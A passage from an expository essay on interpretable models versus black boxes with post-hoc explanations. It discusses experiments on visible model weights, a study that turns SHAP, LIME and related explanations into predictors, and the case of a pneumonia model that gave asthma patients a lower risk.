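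Two more experiments suggest why visible weights made people worse at correcting the model's mistake. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. They also found that people did worst when all eight weights were displayed, so showing loan officers an EBM with 60 plots might cause similar problems.

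The visible weights did not help these users, but they let Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues see that the formula overvalued bathrooms and design the misleading apartment accordingly. So the best use of a transparent model may be to have an analyst study it before anyone relies on it. Loan officers, for example, could then make their own estimate first, get a warning about unusual applications, and open the formula only when they want it.

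The experiments tested only one linear model on one task, with non-expert participants. A doctor using a familiar scoring system might do better, and the results may not apply to trees or GAMs.

### Keeping the black box and explaining it

A lender could instead keep its most accurate model and add post-hoc explanations. Rudin objects that these explanations can't be trusted unless they match the black box perfectly, in which case they could replace it.

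In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer address this dispute quantitatively by turning explanations into prediction models. For SHAP, they plot the contribution of an input, such as debt, to each person's prediction against the value of that input. They average the contributions within 20 bands of input values to get a curve, then add up the curves for all the inputs. The result is a GAM made entirely from explanations, with only a constant fitted to the data.

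They did the same with LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows, for each value of an input, what the average prediction would be if everyone had that value. An accumulated local effects curve adds up the changes in the prediction over small steps in the input. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The AUC figures below are averages over eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The last column covers all 13 real datasets and gives the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the explanations reproduce.

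| Model | AUC | Black box's variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four) | 0.917 | – |
| GAM with smooth curves, fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | – |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 | 80% |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | – |
| Accumulated local effects curves | 0.870 | 71% |
| LIME curves | 0.845 | 54% |

Selbæk and Hammer say their results tend to count against Rudin's view. The black boxes were more accurate than the GAM, and the SHAP curves predicted the outcomes almost as well as the GAM. A lender could therefore keep the extra accuracy and still learn nearly everything the GAM would have shown.

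The same figures can also support Rudin's argument. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining lead to interactions between inputs, which separate curves cannot show. The lender's SHAP curves would therefore explain only the part of the model that a GAM could have matched, and leave out the part that makes the black box more accurate. If separate curves are enough for the lender's purposes, the lender has reason to use the fitted GAM, which is slightly more accurate than the SHAP curves and whose curves exactly describe the model that makes the decisions.

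The last column of the table is also less reassuring than the AUCs. If SHAP curves reproduce 80% of the variation in the black box's predictions, and those predictions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the curves typically miss a prediction by about 9 points. They could rank borrowers well overall and still give a wrong explanation of the decision about one applicant.

The SHAP values for that applicant can still be correct. By design, they add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The error occurs when someone uses the average pattern across past applicants to predict how the model will treat a new one. An applicant who asks what would happen with less debt needs that kind of prediction, and running the black box again on the altered application is safer than reading the answer off a SHAP plot.

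The study has other limits. It left out EBMs with pairs, which might have closed some of the gap. The black-box figure averages four types of model, so the best one for each dataset may have had a larger lead. Selbæk and Hammer excluded one dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on it with one type of model that it dominated the averages, and they did not test other numbers of bands for the SHAP and LIME curves. Most importantly, no people took part. They acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and still be useless to a reader.

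Checking the quality of an explanation is also difficult. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged version scored better about two-thirds of the time on two established measures, complexity and sparseness. Explanations score well on those measures if they concentrate on a few inputs, whether or not those inputs are the right ones. Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who try to satisfy users might produce plausible but misleading explanations.

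Rudin's dilemma is therefore strongest when a GAM is nearly as accurate as the black box, as it was here. It is weaker when the black box is much more accurate, because even an imperfect explanation of it may be worth having.

### What a small loss of accuracy can buy

The best-known example of a readable model's benefit comes from a 2015 pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Their GAM predicted patients' risk of death, and it gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. As Lipton recounts, patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because they received more aggressive treatment.

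Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get this treatment, but 20% would die without it, and that 10% of all other patients die. An accurate model trained on the records would rank the asthma patients as the safest. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would send them home first, and their risk of death would rise from 5% to 20%.

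A test on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set received the same treatment. Removing the asthma term from the GAM might lower its test score, although the model would be safer to use. A doctor looking at the plot for asthma can see that it contradicts medical knowledge. The modeller can then change that term and know exactly how every prediction will change, as long as no other column, such as one for asthma medicine, carries the same information.

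A SHAP plot of a black box might also have revealed the same pattern. The GAM's clearer advantage is that the modeller can correct it directly, whereas in a forest the effect of asthma may be spread over hundreds of trees. With either model, someone with medical knowledge has to look for the problem, and the apartment experiments show how easily people miss even a visible one.

Lenders have a similar problem with inputs that borrowers can manipulate. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Their score rises, but they are no more able to repay. An analyst who can read the model can see how much the debt ratio affects the score and reduce that effect, although publishing the formula would also show borrowers what to manipulate.

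The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, patients may benefit more from careful tests of whether a system is accurate and reliable than from a requirement that doctors be able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medical theories that seemed convincing have often turned out to be wrong. Lipton had already argued that building transparent models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care.

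London's argument is persuasive when researchers can test a system in the way that doctors will use it. If a trial shows that a black box saves more lives than a GAM, it would be hard to justify withholding the black box just because nobody can read it. But the pneumonia model would have passed a test on past records, and a trial might have exposed its flaw only after asthma patients had been harmed. If a hospital has a few hundred old records and no means to run a trial, its doctors have few ways to find such a flaw other than inspecting the model, so it is probably worth giving up a little measured accuracy for a model they can inspect.
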